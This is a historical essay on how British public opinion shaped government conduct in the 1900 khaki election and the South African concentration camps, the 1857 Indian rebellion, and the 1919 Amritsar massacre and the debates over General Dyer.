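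Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, led the attack on the Liberals. Baston (2015), in *The general election of 1900*, quotes his slogan as "Every seat lost to the Government is a seat gained to the Boers", while Sharpe gives a shorter version in which a vote for the Liberal was a vote for the Boer. Conservative headquarters issued leaflets with titles such as "Radical Enemies of their Country".

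The Liberals struggled to mount a campaign. Their chief whip, Herbert Gladstone, complained of "disgusting rebuffs" when he asked for money, and many possible candidates declined to stand. The party's manifesto criticised the diplomacy that had led to war and the opportunism of the election, but it also praised the "genius" of the commander-in-chief, Lord Roberts, who had already begun burning Boer farms. The main opposition party's manifesto therefore offered little to voters who were uneasy about the burning.

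### How the majority arose

The Unionists won a majority of 134 over all other parties, although they received only about 200,000 more votes than the Liberals.

| | Votes (millions) | Share | Seats | Seats won unopposed | Seats won in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionists | 1.77 | 50.3% | 402 | 163 | 239 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 45.0% | 183 | 22 | 161 |
| Irish Nationalists, Labour and others | 0.2 | 4.7% | 85 | 58 | 27 |

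In the 427 constituencies that held a vote, the Unionists won 239 seats and everyone else 188, a majority of 51. The rest of their majority, 83 seats, came from places where only one party stood. Baston calculates that the Liberals left so many seats uncontested that they would have needed to win 313 of the 382 they fought to get a majority.

Those 83 seats reflected real support, since parties mostly leave a seat uncontested when they expect to lose it. The national vote totals leave out 163 Unionist strongholds but only 22 Liberal ones, so they probably understate support for the government. Elsewhere the system did favour the Unionists. In Scotland the Liberals won slightly more votes but took 34 seats to the Unionists' 38.

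The result looks less like a patriotic surge when compared with the election of 1895. The Unionists had won 411 seats in 1895, nine more than in 1900, and their share of the vote barely changed. The war seems to have restored a shrinking majority, which is consistent with the by-elections. Turnout was 75.1 per cent, the lowest of the eight general elections between 1885 and 1910, whereas far more Germans than usual voted in 1907. The low British turnout may be partly due to the register, which was more than a year old and still listed men who had moved, died or gone to South Africa.

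Salisbury was puzzled by his victory. No party in his experience had won two such majorities in a row, and he hoped that the causes were accidental. He also wondered whether successive extensions of the vote had reached "a layer of pure combativeness" in the population. If he believed this, he would not have expected voters to reward restraint.

### What the voters were choosing

Historians have argued about whether the war decided the election. Price, in *Khaki Election 1900*, accepts that the national campaign was about South Africa, but argues that local issues still mattered a great deal. Farming or quarrels over ritual in the Church of England dominated some constituencies, and he thinks working-class voters cared more about social reform than the war. In his view, the war was the main issue chiefly where the Liberal candidate was a known pro-Boer or where few voters were working-class.

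Readman (2001), in *The Conservative Party, Patriotism, and British Politics*, argues that patriotism was central to the election. Of the 49 surviving Conservative campaign leaflets, 34 deal with South Africa, foreign policy or the armed forces, and at most 14 with domestic subjects. One historian had argued that the party did not really campaign on the war, since its handbook for speakers had no chapter on it. Readman replies that the handbook's own explanation for the omission was that everybody already knew the story. He also disputes Price's use of the turnout, since men may stay at home for reasons other than apathy.

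Speeches follow the same pattern as the leaflets. In a sample of speeches by the two parties' national leaders, the word "war" occurs 16 times in 1895 and 389 times in 1900. Leaflets and speeches are evidence only of what politicians thought would win votes. The by-elections are better evidence of what did, and Sharpe concludes from them that the war was the decisive factor and that Price's constituencies were minor exceptions to a national trend.

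Battersea, in south London, is a good test of Price's argument because historians had often cited it as a place the patriotic mood did not reach. Its MP, John Burns, opposed the war, and a crowd had broken his windows after the relief of Mafeking. Burns held the seat, but Sharpe's *Empire, Patriotism and the Working-Class Electorate* (2009) shows that the war was the most prominent issue there too and helped the Conservative win an unusually high share of the vote. In the working men's club of South West Ham, the radicals discovered after the result that some of their fellow members were proud Conservatives, according to a club newspaper that Readman cites.

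The Conservatives won 51 of London's 59 seats in 1900, according to Reviews in History's *Popular Conservatism in Imperial London 1868-1906*. This is weaker evidence of support for the war than it looks, because Readman notes that the Unionists had been almost as dominant there in 1895, before the war began.

Readman and Sharpe make the stronger case about the result, though Price is right that the war did not matter equally everywhere. Sharpe cites a calculation by the historian John Auld that pro-Boer candidates did around three per cent worse than the average Liberal. That was enough to lose a close seat, but it also means that most people who were ready to vote Liberal would vote for an opponent of the war. Voters punished dissent much less severely than the crowds that had attacked opponents' meetings over the previous year.

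The 1900 election is good evidence that about half of voters approved of the war, or at least preferred the party waging it. It is almost no evidence of what they thought about the camps, because the army set up one of the earliest, at Bloemfontein, in about the month that Parliament dissolved, and there was not yet a policy for voters to approve.

### Farms, camps and Emily Hobhouse

Boer guerrillas got food and shelter from their own farms, so Roberts burned the farms. Lord Kitchener, who succeeded him at the end of 1900, went further and cleared whole districts. Elizabeth van Heyningen, in *A tool for modernisation* (2010), calls the policy ill-considered and poorly planned. Nobody had worked out where the displaced families would live, and the early camps lacked tents and other necessities. Rations were similar to those in other institutions of the time, and too small for women and children.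 The army had already contaminated many of the country's main water sources with typhoid. When measles reached the camps, most children from isolated farms had never been exposed to it, and those who caught it in the crowded conditions often died of pneumonia afterwards.

Emily Hobhouse, who had raised money for Boer women and children, reached Cape Town in December 1900 and spent the next few months visiting camps. Alfred Milner, the senior British official in South Africa, refused to let her travel north of Bloemfontein (South African History Online). She sailed home in May 1901 and found that hardly anyone in London knew about the camps. In *Part II Chapter 3 June to December* of her own account, she recalls that the editor of a prominent London newspaper believed there was only one women's camp, somewhere near Cape Town, when there were nearly forty.

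Emily Hobhouse went to the War Secretary, St John Brodrick, before she went to the press. On 4 June 1901 she spent an hour telling him that most of the women had been forced into the camps, that supplies were short, and that any improvement was lost as more families arrived. He listened kindly and asked for her suggestions in writing. She also saw Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader. On 14 June he told Liberals at a dinner that the government claimed the war was over, and asked, "When is a war not a war?" He answered that it was when Britain carried it on "by methods of barbarism in South Africa".

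Even many of his supporters thought this a blunder, Sharpe writes, because they heard it as an insult to the troops. Campbell-Bannerman quickly explained that he had accused no officer or soldier of cruelty. The Liberal Imperialists, the wing of his party that supported the war, denounced him, and H. H. Asquith's followers arranged a dinner in Asquith's honour that looked like a challenge for the leadership. The patriotic feeling of the 1900 election now made it harder to oppose a policy that voters had not considered then. People took criticism of the camps as criticism of the army, so critics had to spend much of their effort denying that they meant to attack it. When David Lloyd George attacked the camps three days later, he too insisted that the government was at fault and that he had no wish to attack Kitchener.

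Lloyd George forced a debate on 17 June, just after Brodrick had told the House that about 63,000 people were in the camps and that 336 had died in the Transvaal camps in May, 250 of them children (Hansard). Lloyd George compared the worst death rate among soldiers in the field, 52 per thousand a year, with a rate of 450 in the Johannesburg camp, which he had calculated by scaling up three bad weeks. Brodrick's figure of 80 deaths there in the whole of May, among about 3,100 people, works out at roughly 300 per thousand a year, still six times the soldiers' rate.

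He also said that, until recently, families with a man still fighting had received smaller rations than the others, and that their children under six had got no meat on five days of the week. By his account, Brodrick had indignantly denied this when he first heard of it, then found that it was true and stopped it (Hansard). A question in Parliament had therefore improved some children's rations before the debate began.

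The government won the vote by 253 to 134, according to *Concentration Camps*, a Press Association cable to overseas newspapers, though other accounts give 252 to 149. About fifty Liberal Imperialists abstained. One of them, Richard Haldane, told the House that the government was showing all possible humanity. Brodrick blamed the Boer men for leaving their families to be fed by the enemy, and pointed to the difficulty of supplying 63,000 people and an army over single railway lines. The Spectator thought his reply "fair and temperate".

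Hobhouse was watching when government members drowned out another Liberal, Herbert Lewis, with shouts for a vote as he tried to describe the suffering. She had believed something very close to the restraint hypothesis, that English people would respond at once if they clearly understood the facts. "I was wrong," she wrote of that evening, and she found the indifference of the House crueller than anything she had seen in South Africa.

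### What the exposure achieved

She was only partly wrong. Her report came out within days of the debate, and even by her own account it aroused a good deal of sympathy. Several charities offered to send helpers. On 27 June Brodrick sent her the government's answers to her proposals, and on paper he accepted several of them. Women with friends or means could leave the camps, unless there was a military objection. But he would not promise to stop bringing in more families. He had told the Commons that the numbers depended "entirely on military considerations" (Hansard).

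Hobhouse thought the permission to leave was never put into practice, and that it would have saved many lives if it had been. The government also turned down the charities and refused to let her go back. She sailed in October anyway, but the authorities at Cape Town would not let her in.

Instead Brodrick sent a commission of six women under Millicent Fawcett, a leader of the campaign for women's votes and a supporter of the war. He told Hobhouse that he wanted people free from any suspicion of partiality, but she wrote in her book that two of the women had already taken sides. One was Jane Waterson, a doctor at the Cape who had criticised Hobhouse. According to South African History Online, some saw Waterson's appointment as an attempted cover-up. But the women toured the camps between August and December 1901, confirmed what Hobhouse had said, and asked for more food and nurses immediately.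 Their finding is more convincing because their politics gave them reason to prefer a different one.

In November Chamberlain told Milner to make sure that "all possible steps" were being taken to reduce the deaths, and civilians took over the camps from the army (*Second Boer War concentration camps*, an online encyclopedia article). Milner recruited perhaps 50 doctors and more than 100 nurses in Britain.

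Contemporaries measured mortality as a yearly rate, calculated as the number of people per thousand who would die if one month's deaths were repeated for twelve months. Historians usually say that the rate for all the white camps fell from 344 per thousand in October 1901 to 69 in February 1902, or from about 29 deaths per thousand people a month to about 6. The yearly rate later dropped to around 20 per thousand.

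Death rates in some camps were far higher. At Brandfort the rate in October 1901 reached 1,166 per thousand a year, which would have killed the whole camp within a year. The doctor at Mafeking calculated a rate of 4,133 for children under twelve, which means that about a third of them died that month. Fawcett's commission had visited in August and found a fairly healthy camp (*Mafeking*, British Concentration Camps of the South African War, University of Cape Town database). Measles broke out soon afterwards. The overworked doctor, Kaufmann, had already asked for help, but his superiors had answered that larger camps managed with one doctor.

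The epidemic would probably have died down without the reforms, but they probably made the death rate fall faster and kept it low. Van Heyningen gives modern medicine a major part in the fall, and the better rations and water supply must have helped. But she shows that the older a camp was, the earlier its deaths peaked, as one would expect if measles ran through the children and then had nobody left to infect. Isolation camps came too late to stop it. Deaths in the white camps as a whole peaked in October, while the commission was still travelling. Reform would have been most useful in June 1901, when Hobhouse met Brodrick, but the government used the summer to choose a committee.

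A member told the Commons that 14,284 children and 2,484 adults had died by the end of January 1902 (Hansard). The usual total for Boer deaths is 27,927, from a list an official compiled after the war, but Van Heyningen calls that figure inaccurate. Few people died in the last months of the war, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the returns behind the Commons figure had missed thousands of earlier deaths.

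### Why a public that backed the war could improve the camps

Supporters of the war could back the reformers' demands, as Fawcett did, because providing more milk and nurses for children did not require voting against the army, withdrawing the troops or returning the Transvaal. The government conceded tents and doctors while it continued clearing farms. Brodrick refused Hobhouse's demands when they affected the military plan, as when she asked that no more families be brought in.

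Boer women also had advantages in winning sympathy. They were white and Protestant, and British newspaper readers could imagine being in their place. Some had relatives in Cape Colony who offered to take them in, and others wrote petitions that Lloyd George could read to the House. Krebs notes that the rest of Europe was also denouncing the way Britain fought. Milner had a reason to improve the camps that had little to do with opinion in Britain. He needed the Boers as subjects after the war, and their children were dying in his care. Van Heyningen argues that he came to see the camps as a way of showing the Boers the benefits of British rule, with hospitals, drains and classes in infant care. But he was slow to act until the scandal broke.

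It is also doubtful that the public as a whole moved the government. The majority in the Commons voted the critics down. The Liberals were divided, and in December 1901 a crowd in Birmingham rioted at a meeting where Lloyd George was to speak, as crowds had done before anyone had heard of the camps. As Mill would have expected, most of the pressure came from a small number of informed critics: Hobhouse, some newspapers and a few dozen persistent MPs, backed by people who wrote letters and gave money. Their numbers grew, and that same December the National Liberal Federation, which represented the party's local activists, passed a resolution on the camps broadly in line with Campbell-Bannerman's position. The wider public mattered mostly because ministers could not be sure how it would react to the next month's deaths.

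The government had to publish the deaths in the camps, and this may have mattered more than any speech. C. P. Scott, who edited the *Manchester Guardian* and sat in the Commons, asked on 20 June for regular returns from every camp, and Brodrick agreed to monthly ones. From then on, the government's opponents had new figures to use against it every month.

### The camps for Black Africans

The clearances removed about as many Black people as white. Most of the Black people were tenants and labourers on Boer farms, and the army put them in separate camps with worse shelter and food. Historians know of 14,154 deaths there, and the real number may be 20,000 or more. Deaths peaked in December 1901, two months later than in the white camps. Officials later destroyed most of the records, so van Heyningen can only say that Black children probably died at least as fast as white ones.

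In June 1901 the Commons had a chance to take an interest in the "native" camps. Lloyd George asked whether the 336 deaths in the Transvaal covered those camps as well as the white ones, and Brodrick said he thought they did. On 20 June Scott requested figures from the white camps and, "so far as practicable, similar Returns for the native camps" (Hansard). When he asked again a few weeks later, he mentioned only white men, women and children, and Brodrick promised a monthly return of "the white persons in these camps" (Hansard).

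Scott was as humane and well informed as any critic of the war, and nothing suggests he meant to abandon anybody. He may have thought a smaller request more likely to succeed. But the pressure on the government depended on those monthly figures, and the ones he was promised left out the Black dead. Hobhouse had also paid them little attention, and the commission's job was to examine the conditions of women and children in the white camps. No relatives in Cape Town were offering to take in Black inmates, no European newspaper had adopted their cause, and Milner had no plan to win them over by providing nurses.

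The opponents of the war had also built their case on the rights of small nations, by which they meant the Boers. Black Africans were a difficulty for these pro-Boers, since many supporters of the war justified it by the way Boers treated Black people. Those supporters did not press the issue of the Black camps any harder than the pro-Boers did. The British public acquiesced in the Black camps, but very few people had been told that there was anything to object to.

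### The defeat of 1906

The Unionists lost their majority in the election of January 1906, winning fewer than 160 seats to the Liberals' 397. Campbell-Bannerman, the new prime minister, had given the speech that was expected to end his career less than five years earlier.

Sharpe gives several reasons for the change that explain it better than the camps do, beginning with the war itself. Voters asked why the world's largest empire had needed two and a half years to beat two small republics, and why so many of the men who volunteered had been unfit to serve. An education bill in 1902 angered Nonconformists by proposing public money for church schools. In 1903 Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs on foreign goods, which split his own side and united the Liberals in defence of free trade. The government then let the Transvaal mines import Chinese labourers on restrictive contracts. Liberals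 attacked this as inhumane and as an insult to British workers who might have wanted the jobs. It is impossible to tell which objection won more votes.

The Liberals had changed as well. They promised not to introduce Irish self-government in the coming parliament, and their new Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had been a leading Liberal Imperialist. Sharpe thinks the defeat of 1900 taught the party to stop looking unpatriotic. If so, its victory is poor evidence that voters had come to agree with the pro-Boers.

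The electoral system again made the change look bigger than it was. The Unionists won about 43 per cent of the vote but less than a quarter of the seats, partly because a pact between the Liberals and the new Labour Party stopped them from splitting the vote against the Unionists.

The 1906 election shows that approval of a war can be short-lived. The khaki majority gave the Unionists one more term, but patriotism did not save them once the fighting had stopped and people were thinking about the price of bread. The same voters could cheer a war and later reject the party that had fought it, without judging how it had fought. A minister who feared in 1901 that the camps would lose him his seat would have been wrong, but he could not have known that at the time, and his uncertainty was of some help to the people held in the camps.

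Campbell-Bannerman's government kept his promise to the Boers. It granted self-government to the Transvaal at the end of 1906 and to the Orange River Colony in 1907, and restricted the vote in both to white men.

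## British opinion harsher than the government: India in 1857 and Amritsar in 1919

Critics of the South African camps wanted the government to be kinder, but over India the pressure twice came from people who supported harsher measures than the government did. In 1857 much of the British press thought the governor-general too gentle with rebels, and in 1920 many Conservatives thought the government had treated a general unfairly by censuring him for shooting several hundred people at Amritsar.

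### The rebellion and the stories about it

In 1857 the East India Company governed most of India on Britain's behalf, and its army was made up mostly of Indian soldiers, called sepoys. Many of them already had grievances when a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims. A court martial at Meerut harshly sentenced cavalrymen who refused the cartridges. On 10 May their comrades mutinied, killed Europeans in the town and went on to Delhi, where they proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor their ruler. Landowners and peasants joined in across the upper Ganges plain, and fighting continued well into 1858. One rough estimate puts British deaths at 6,000 and Indian deaths at 800,000 or more, though the Indian figure includes famine and disease and depends on dubious population counts.

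At Cawnpore (now Kanpur) about 900 people, 300 of them soldiers, held out for three weeks against the forces of Nana Sahib, a dispossessed Maratha prince. He promised them safe passage to Allahabad. When they reached the boats in late June, his troops opened fire and killed most of the men. The rebels kept the surviving women and children in a nearby house. In mid-July, as a British relief force approached, they killed about 200 prisoners and threw the bodies down a well.

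News took about six weeks to reach London, so most readers learned of Cawnpore around the end of the summer. By then the newspapers were also full of stories about the rape and mutilation of Englishwomen, many of them false. The Times printed a detailed account of outrages against women in Delhi. Karl Marx, writing for a New York newspaper, pointed out that the clergyman who wrote it lived in Bangalore, more than a thousand miles away. The philanthropist Lord Shaftesbury told a meeting that Lady Canning, the governor-general's wife, had written of ladies arriving in Calcutta with their ears and noses cut off. He later had to admit that he had not seen the letter. William Muir, who ran British intelligence at Agra, asked officials across the region what they knew and found no trustworthy evidence of rape. His findings did little to change British opinion. German newspapers spread very similar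 stories about the Herero in 1904.

In September 1857 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay wrote in his journal of "one terrible cry for revenge" and noted that the peace societies and the societies for protecting native peoples had fallen silent. Reports of forty mutineers blown from cannon at Peshawar had delighted people who, three weeks earlier, had opposed all capital punishment. Macaulay felt the same anger and was a little ashamed of it. The Times called for a mutineer's carcass to be hung from every tree and gable end in Delhi.

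On 4 October Charles Dickens wrote to his friend Angela Burdett-Coutts, "I wish I were Commander in Chief of India." In another letter he imagined holding that post and politely telling the "Hindoo gentry" that he meant "to exterminate the Race from the face of the earth". MyInd's *Re-Examining The Legacy of Charles Dickens* quotes both letters. Dickens was exaggerating for friends, and his sixteen-year-old son had sailed for India that July. The letters were private, so they can't have influenced anyone much, but they are a good indication of what a man known for his sympathy with the poor felt able to write.

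Three days later the country kept an official day of fasting and prayer. Charles Spurgeon, the most popular preacher of the time, described the sepoys to more than 20,000 people at the Crystal Palace as murderers whom the law must punish. Many other preachers blamed Britain too, though usually for tolerating Hinduism and seldom for how it had governed.

### Canning's order

Charles Canning, the governor-general, had approved emergency laws in May and June that let officials try and hang rebels on the spot. Officials and civilian volunteers used these powers so freely that on 31 July he issued a resolution to limit their use. In it he told magistrates to distinguish between sepoys whose regiments had murdered their officers and those who had merely deserted, and warned them against burning villages. The resolution did not stop the executions, and the army was still free to try mutineers and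 put them to death.

When the text reached London in October, newspapers mocked him as "Clemency Canning". *Punch* drew him patting a sepoy on the head and making him promise to be good. Europeans in Calcutta were angrier still. At the end of 1857 they petitioned the Queen to recall him and called for "vigorous repression and punishment", on the ground that only power and fear could influence Indians. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy, read the passage aloud to the House of Lords in 1920, in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Punjab Disturbances*. The petitioners were settlers and traders with their own lives and property at risk, so their petition is weak evidence of opinion in Britain. But they expected sympathy from London, and in the autumn of 1857 most newspapers there would have given it.

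Some prominent people did object. Benjamin Disraeli, then a leader of the Conservative opposition, had already argued in the Commons that the uprising was a national revolt with real causes. At the end of September he protested to a country audience in Buckinghamshire against taking Nana Sahib as a model for the British soldier. He said he had read things that made him think England was about to give up Jesus and revive the worship of Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children.

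Canning wrote to Queen Victoria on 25 September about the "rabid and indiscriminate vindictiveness" of the Europeans around him. She replied on 9 November that she shared his sorrow at the "unchristian spirit" the public was showing towards Indians, "alas! also to a great extent here". She did not think the mood would last, and blamed it on horror at reported killings of women and children, some of which had never happened.

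William Howard Russell, who had exposed the army's failures in the Crimean War, arrived in India for The Times early in 1858. At Cawnpore he learned that the appeals for vengeance on the walls of the house where the women died, supposedly written by the victims, had been added after the relief force entered. He also described British officers who had Muslim prisoners sewn into pigskins before hanging them, and called such practices disgraceful. The Times had earlier demanded mass hangings. That it was now paying for evidence against them suggests that readers were by then willing to hear it.

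Lord Palmerston's government kept Canning in office. In August 1858 Parliament ended the Company's rule, and on 1 November a royal proclamation offered a pardon to rebels who went home peacefully, except those who had taken part in murdering British subjects. It promised leaders of the revolt only their lives. The Queen had asked her ministers for a more generous text than their first draft, with more about religious toleration.

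Canning could also be harsher than ministers in London. In March 1858 he announced that the government would confiscate the land of nearly all the landowners of Oudh, the kingdom at the centre of the revolt. Lord Ellenborough, the minister for India in the new Conservative government, reprimanded him for severity and let the reprimand become public. Ellenborough had to resign over it, but the Commons was mostly interested in whether the affair would bring down the cabinet.

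### Whether the anger at home reached India

The worst early reprisals can't have been a response to opinion in Britain. London did not hear of the mutiny at Meerut until the last days of June, and by then Colonel James Neill's troops had hanged large numbers of people at Benares and Allahabad and burned villages along the roads. Neill's first hangings came before anyone had died at Cawnpore, although the London Review of Books' *Amritsar 1919*, a review of a book by the historian Kim Wagner, presents his hangings as revenge for the killings there. After the Cawnpore killings in July, Neill made prisoners lick the blood from the floor before he hanged them. In the Punjab, Frederick Cooper, the deputy commissioner of Amritsar, shot more than two hundred unarmed prisoners at the beginning of August and let others suffocate in a bastion, which he proudly compared to the Black Hole of Calcutta.

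The timing of British anger supports the same conclusion. Calls for vengeance were loudest in September and October, so the newspapers carrying them reached India in November and December. By then, British troops had already done much of their killing in Delhi, which they had taken in September. London papers were still reporting the city's fall on 31 October.

Opinion at home may have had more influence on the second half of the war. Reinforcements who sailed in the summer and autumn had read the atrocity stories before they embarked, and British newspapers must have encouraged the Europeans in Calcutta who wanted Canning dismissed. This is thin evidence, and nothing shows that a particular village would have survived if the press had been calmer. The public could have forced Canning out, but it failed to. He had the support of a secure government and the Queen, and the rebellion was failing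 by the time his critics might have organised. Edward Thompson, in *The Other Side of the Medal*, traces British indifference to India back to the time when India was the business of a private trading company. Indifference probably helped Canning in 1858, as most people stopped paying attention.

### The shooting at Amritsar

The British in India and their families kept telling the stories of 1857 for the next sixty years. In the spring of 1919 Indians were protesting against the Rowlatt Act, which made emergency wartime powers permanent. On 10 April soldiers fired on a crowd in Amritsar going to demand the release of two popular leaders, as Lal (1993) recounts in *Women in the Punjab Disturbances of 1919*. Rioters then burned banks, murdered several Europeans and beat a mission teacher, Marcella Sherwood, leaving her badly injured.

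Brigadier General Reginald Dyer took command the next day and banned public meetings. On the afternoon of 13 April he heard that thousands of people had gathered in the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled area of waste ground with few exits. He marched in with fifty riflemen, gave no warning, and had them fire into the thickest parts of the crowd for about ten minutes, using 1,650 rounds. Then he left without helping the wounded. The official count was 379 dead. Wagner estimates 500 to 700 (RealClearBooks, *Reviewing a Massacre*, 2019), and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, put the total nearer 1,500 (1914-1918-online, *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre*). Six days later Dyer ordered any Indian using the street where the mob had attacked Sherwood to go along it on all fours.

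Dyer's own evidence did him more harm than any witness against him. He told the official inquiry that he might well have cleared the ground without firing, but he thought people would have come back and laughed. He had kept shooting to produce "a sufficient moral effect" throughout the Punjab. In a despatch excerpted in *Dyer's Conduct on 13th April 1919*, the government called this a "complete violation" of the rule that soldiers dealing with civil disorder must use as little force as they can.

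Dyer's punishment was light, and nobody prosecuted him. The commander-in-chief in India removed him from his post and told him he would get no further employment there, which put him on half pay fourteen months before he was due to retire. In his speech to the Commons as War Secretary, Churchill (1920, *Churchill on Jallianwala Bagh Massacre 1919*) said that the India Office and the commander-in-chief had also recommended retiring Dyer from the army. The Army Council, which managed the army, took no further action, and the cabinet agreed.

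British officials in India knew within a day that the troops at Amritsar had killed about 200 people. Lord Salisbury, son of the prime minister of 1900, read the telegram to the Lords in 1920 and assumed that the India Office had known within hours of its arrival. The British public learned far more about the killings in December 1919, when newspapers reported Dyer's testimony. His supporters in 1920 therefore had much more accurate information than Macaulay's neighbours had.

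### The Dyer fund

On 8 July 1920, the day the Commons debated the case, the *Morning Post*, a right-wing London daily, opened a fund for Dyer under the heading "The Man Who Saved India". It asked readers to make good "the callous and cynical wrong which has been done". Admirers of Governor Edward Eyre of Jamaica had similarly raised money for him in 1866, after he put down a rising there with hundreds of executions. Dyer's fund raised more than £26,000, enough for him to retire in comfort (Business Standard, *Jallianwala Bagh*, 2019).

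*Rudyard Kipling gave £10 for Dyer fund* (Sharma, 2019) reports that Wagner, who studied the subscription lists, put the gifts at between £1 and £50. That range implies between about 500 and 26,000 donors. There were probably some thousands, which is many for a cause of this kind but a tiny fraction of the population. Kipling gave £10, about £500 in today's money. A persistent story credits him with starting the fund, but Wagner found no evidence that he helped to organise it. When Dyer died in 1927, Kipling's tribute was that "he did his duty as he saw it", which leaves open whether Dyer saw it correctly.

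The names donors chose for themselves help to explain why they gave. One signed as "One who remembers 1857". Another was an Englishwoman who had "heard the mob", presumably in or near Amritsar. A third was a widow who remembered reading about the horrors of 1857 as a child. She had read that sepoys mutilated Englishwomen, and now, in her seventies, she was sending money to Dyer, who said he had prevented it from happening again. Business Standard lists only a handful of these names, and Wagner presumably picked the telling ones, so they can't show how common the feeling was. But they do show that the newspapers of 1857 could still affect politics in 1920.

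The paper described the donors as people who had lived in India and knew from experience what was at stake. If that is right, the fund came largely from former officials, officers, planters and their families, whom the British called Anglo-Indians. They voted in Britain and read British newspapers but had the fears and loyalties of settlers. Mill had warned that settlers would always have friends and relations at home to speak for them, and by 1920 many settlers had come home themselves. Not all donors fit this description. Wagner finds that they came from all walks of life and from across the empire.

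The government in India thought its own staff likely to contribute to the fund for Dyer, and forbade them to. Colonel Yate, a Conservative MP, asked in November under what law it had done so. Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, cited a rule on the conduct of government servants and said that nobody had consulted him beforehand (Hansard (1920)). Two weeks later Yate argued that the rule covered only political movements in India and that this was a private subscription, but Montagu stood by the ban (Hansard). The £26,000 therefore leaves out most of the people then serving in India, who probably supported Dyer more strongly than anyone.

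Dyer thanked the donors in the *Morning Post* and said he was proud that so many of his fellow countrymen and women "approve of my conduct at Amritsar".

### The Commons in July 1920

Montagu opened the debate of 8 July for the government. He was a Liberal in a coalition that depended mostly on Unionist votes and had just put through a reform giving Indians a share in provincial government. He argued that an officer who keeps shooting at one crowd to teach others a lesson is "embarking on terrorism to which there is no end" (The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1920)). He asked whether Britain meant to hold India by terror and racial humiliation or by goodwill. Unionist members shouted him down. Montagu was Jewish, and some of the hostility was antisemitic.

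Sir Edward Carson, the leader of the Ulster Unionists, spoke for Dyer. Churchill's reply, now the most famous speech of the debate, called the shooting "a monstrous event" and listed simple questions an officer might ask himself, such as whether the crowd was armed or attacking anyone. Dyer's supporters kept interrupting. When Churchill described how humanely British officers had treated prisoners in the trenches, one asked about the women and children, meaning the British ones in Amritsar. Another asked whether the other side had not started the "frightfulness" three days before.

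Carson moved to cut £100 from the money for Montagu's salary, the customary way of censuring a minister. The House rejected the motion by 230 votes to 129, so more than a third of those voting had sided with Dyer. Almost all of them were Unionists, the larger party in the coalition (The Spectator (1920)). The Spectator, which in 1900 had called the attacks on pro-Boer meetings disgraceful, now praised Carson's speech. It conceded that Dyer "may have fired too long" but said he had never had a proper trial (The Spectator).

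### The Lords and the case for Dyer

On 19 July Lord Finlay, a former Lord Chancellor, asked the House of Lords to deplore the handling of the case as "unjust to that officer" and as a dangerous precedent for keeping order during a rebellion. His speech, in Hansard, is the most careful defence of Dyer in either house. Finlay accepted that no officer should use more force than his purpose required, and he abhorred "frightfulness", which he defined as treating innocent people harshly to produce an effect elsewhere. But he argued that Dyer faced an insurrection across the whole Punjab, so his purpose properly extended beyond Amritsar to the rest of the province. He also argued that this crowd was guilty, because its members knew about the ban and had come to defy it.

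The argument depends on that last point, because if the people in the Bagh had not heard about the ban, the shooting was frightfulness by Finlay's own definition. Dyer had conceded that "a good many" might not have heard. He had paraded his proclamation only through the western half of a city he did not know well, and the Bagh lay outside that half. Curzon pointed out that two fairs were going on that day and that 87 of the 379 identified dead, nearly a quarter, came from outside Amritsar. Finlay said that a warning would have given the mob time to overwhelm ninety men in a narrow entrance. That is a serious point about the first volley, but it can't justify still firing in the tenth minute at people who were trying to climb the walls.

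Salisbury answered that Dyer had been convinced that substantially the whole crowd knew, and that peers should judge him by what he believed at the time. This was the doctrine of "the man on the spot", which ran through the whole debate and held that an officer who acts honestly in a crisis is entitled to his superiors' support. Curzon asked what would follow if Dyer had got his armoured cars into the Bagh, as Dyer said he would have liked to, and had killed four thousand people with machine guns. Dyer would have been just as honest, and on Finlay's principle the government would still have had to back him. Curzon said that a British government that condoned such methods against a riot in Britain would not last 48 hours.

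Dyer's supporters had a better argument about procedure. Dyer had appeared before the inquiry as a witness without being told that he was in effect the accused, the government had taken more than a year to decide, and no court had heard the case. The Archbishop of Canterbury, who opposed the motion, was ready to agree that Dyer had been treated unfairly. He noted that only Lord Ampthill had defended Dyer without reservation. The Spectator reported with approval that Ampthill regarded the shooting "with gratitude and admiration".

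The Lords passed the motion by 129 votes to 86. By coincidence, Dyer also had 129 votes in the Commons. At least eight dukes voted for the motion and none against. Lord Midleton also voted for it. As St John Brodrick, he had been the War Secretary responsible for the camps in South Africa. Alfred Milner, the other official most closely connected with the camps, spoke against the motion for the cabinet. He said he had started with a bias in favour of the soldier and of "stern repression", but that the papers had forced him to change his mind.

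The Lords' vote is therefore weaker evidence of approval for the massacre than it first appears. Some peers were voting on whether Dyer had received a fair hearing. Others were defending officers in general, as Salisbury encouraged by telling the House not to think too much about Dyer himself. The fund is better evidence of approval, though it comes from fewer people. The Archbishop warned that people in India would disregard these distinctions and take the vote as praise for the shooting, as they did.

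Four years later, a libel trial in London gave Indians further evidence of British feeling. Sir Michael O'Dwyer, who had governed the Punjab in 1919, sued an Indian lawyer, Sir Sankaran Nair, over a book that blamed O'Dwyer for the atrocities there. The judge told the jury that Dyer had acted rightly, and after a five-week trial they found for O'Dwyer by eleven to one. When Dyer died in 1927, a gun carriage draped in the Union flag carried his coffin through central London.

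### Officials against a loud part of the public

In both cases the government held out against public opinion. Canning kept his post and his order stood. Many of his angriest critics lived around him in Calcutta, but they had no power to dismiss him. No vote or subscription got Dyer his command back, since the Lords' motion had no legal force and the coalition's majority was too large for Carson's rebels to bring it down. This only partly fits Mill's view that experienced officials are better guardians of a subject population than the people at home, because Neill, Cooper, Dyer and O'Dwyer were experienced officials too. The restraint came from people higher up who had to go on governing the whole of India. Canning needed the sepoys who had stayed loyal and the peasants who grew the food, and Montagu needed Indian politicians to work his reforms.

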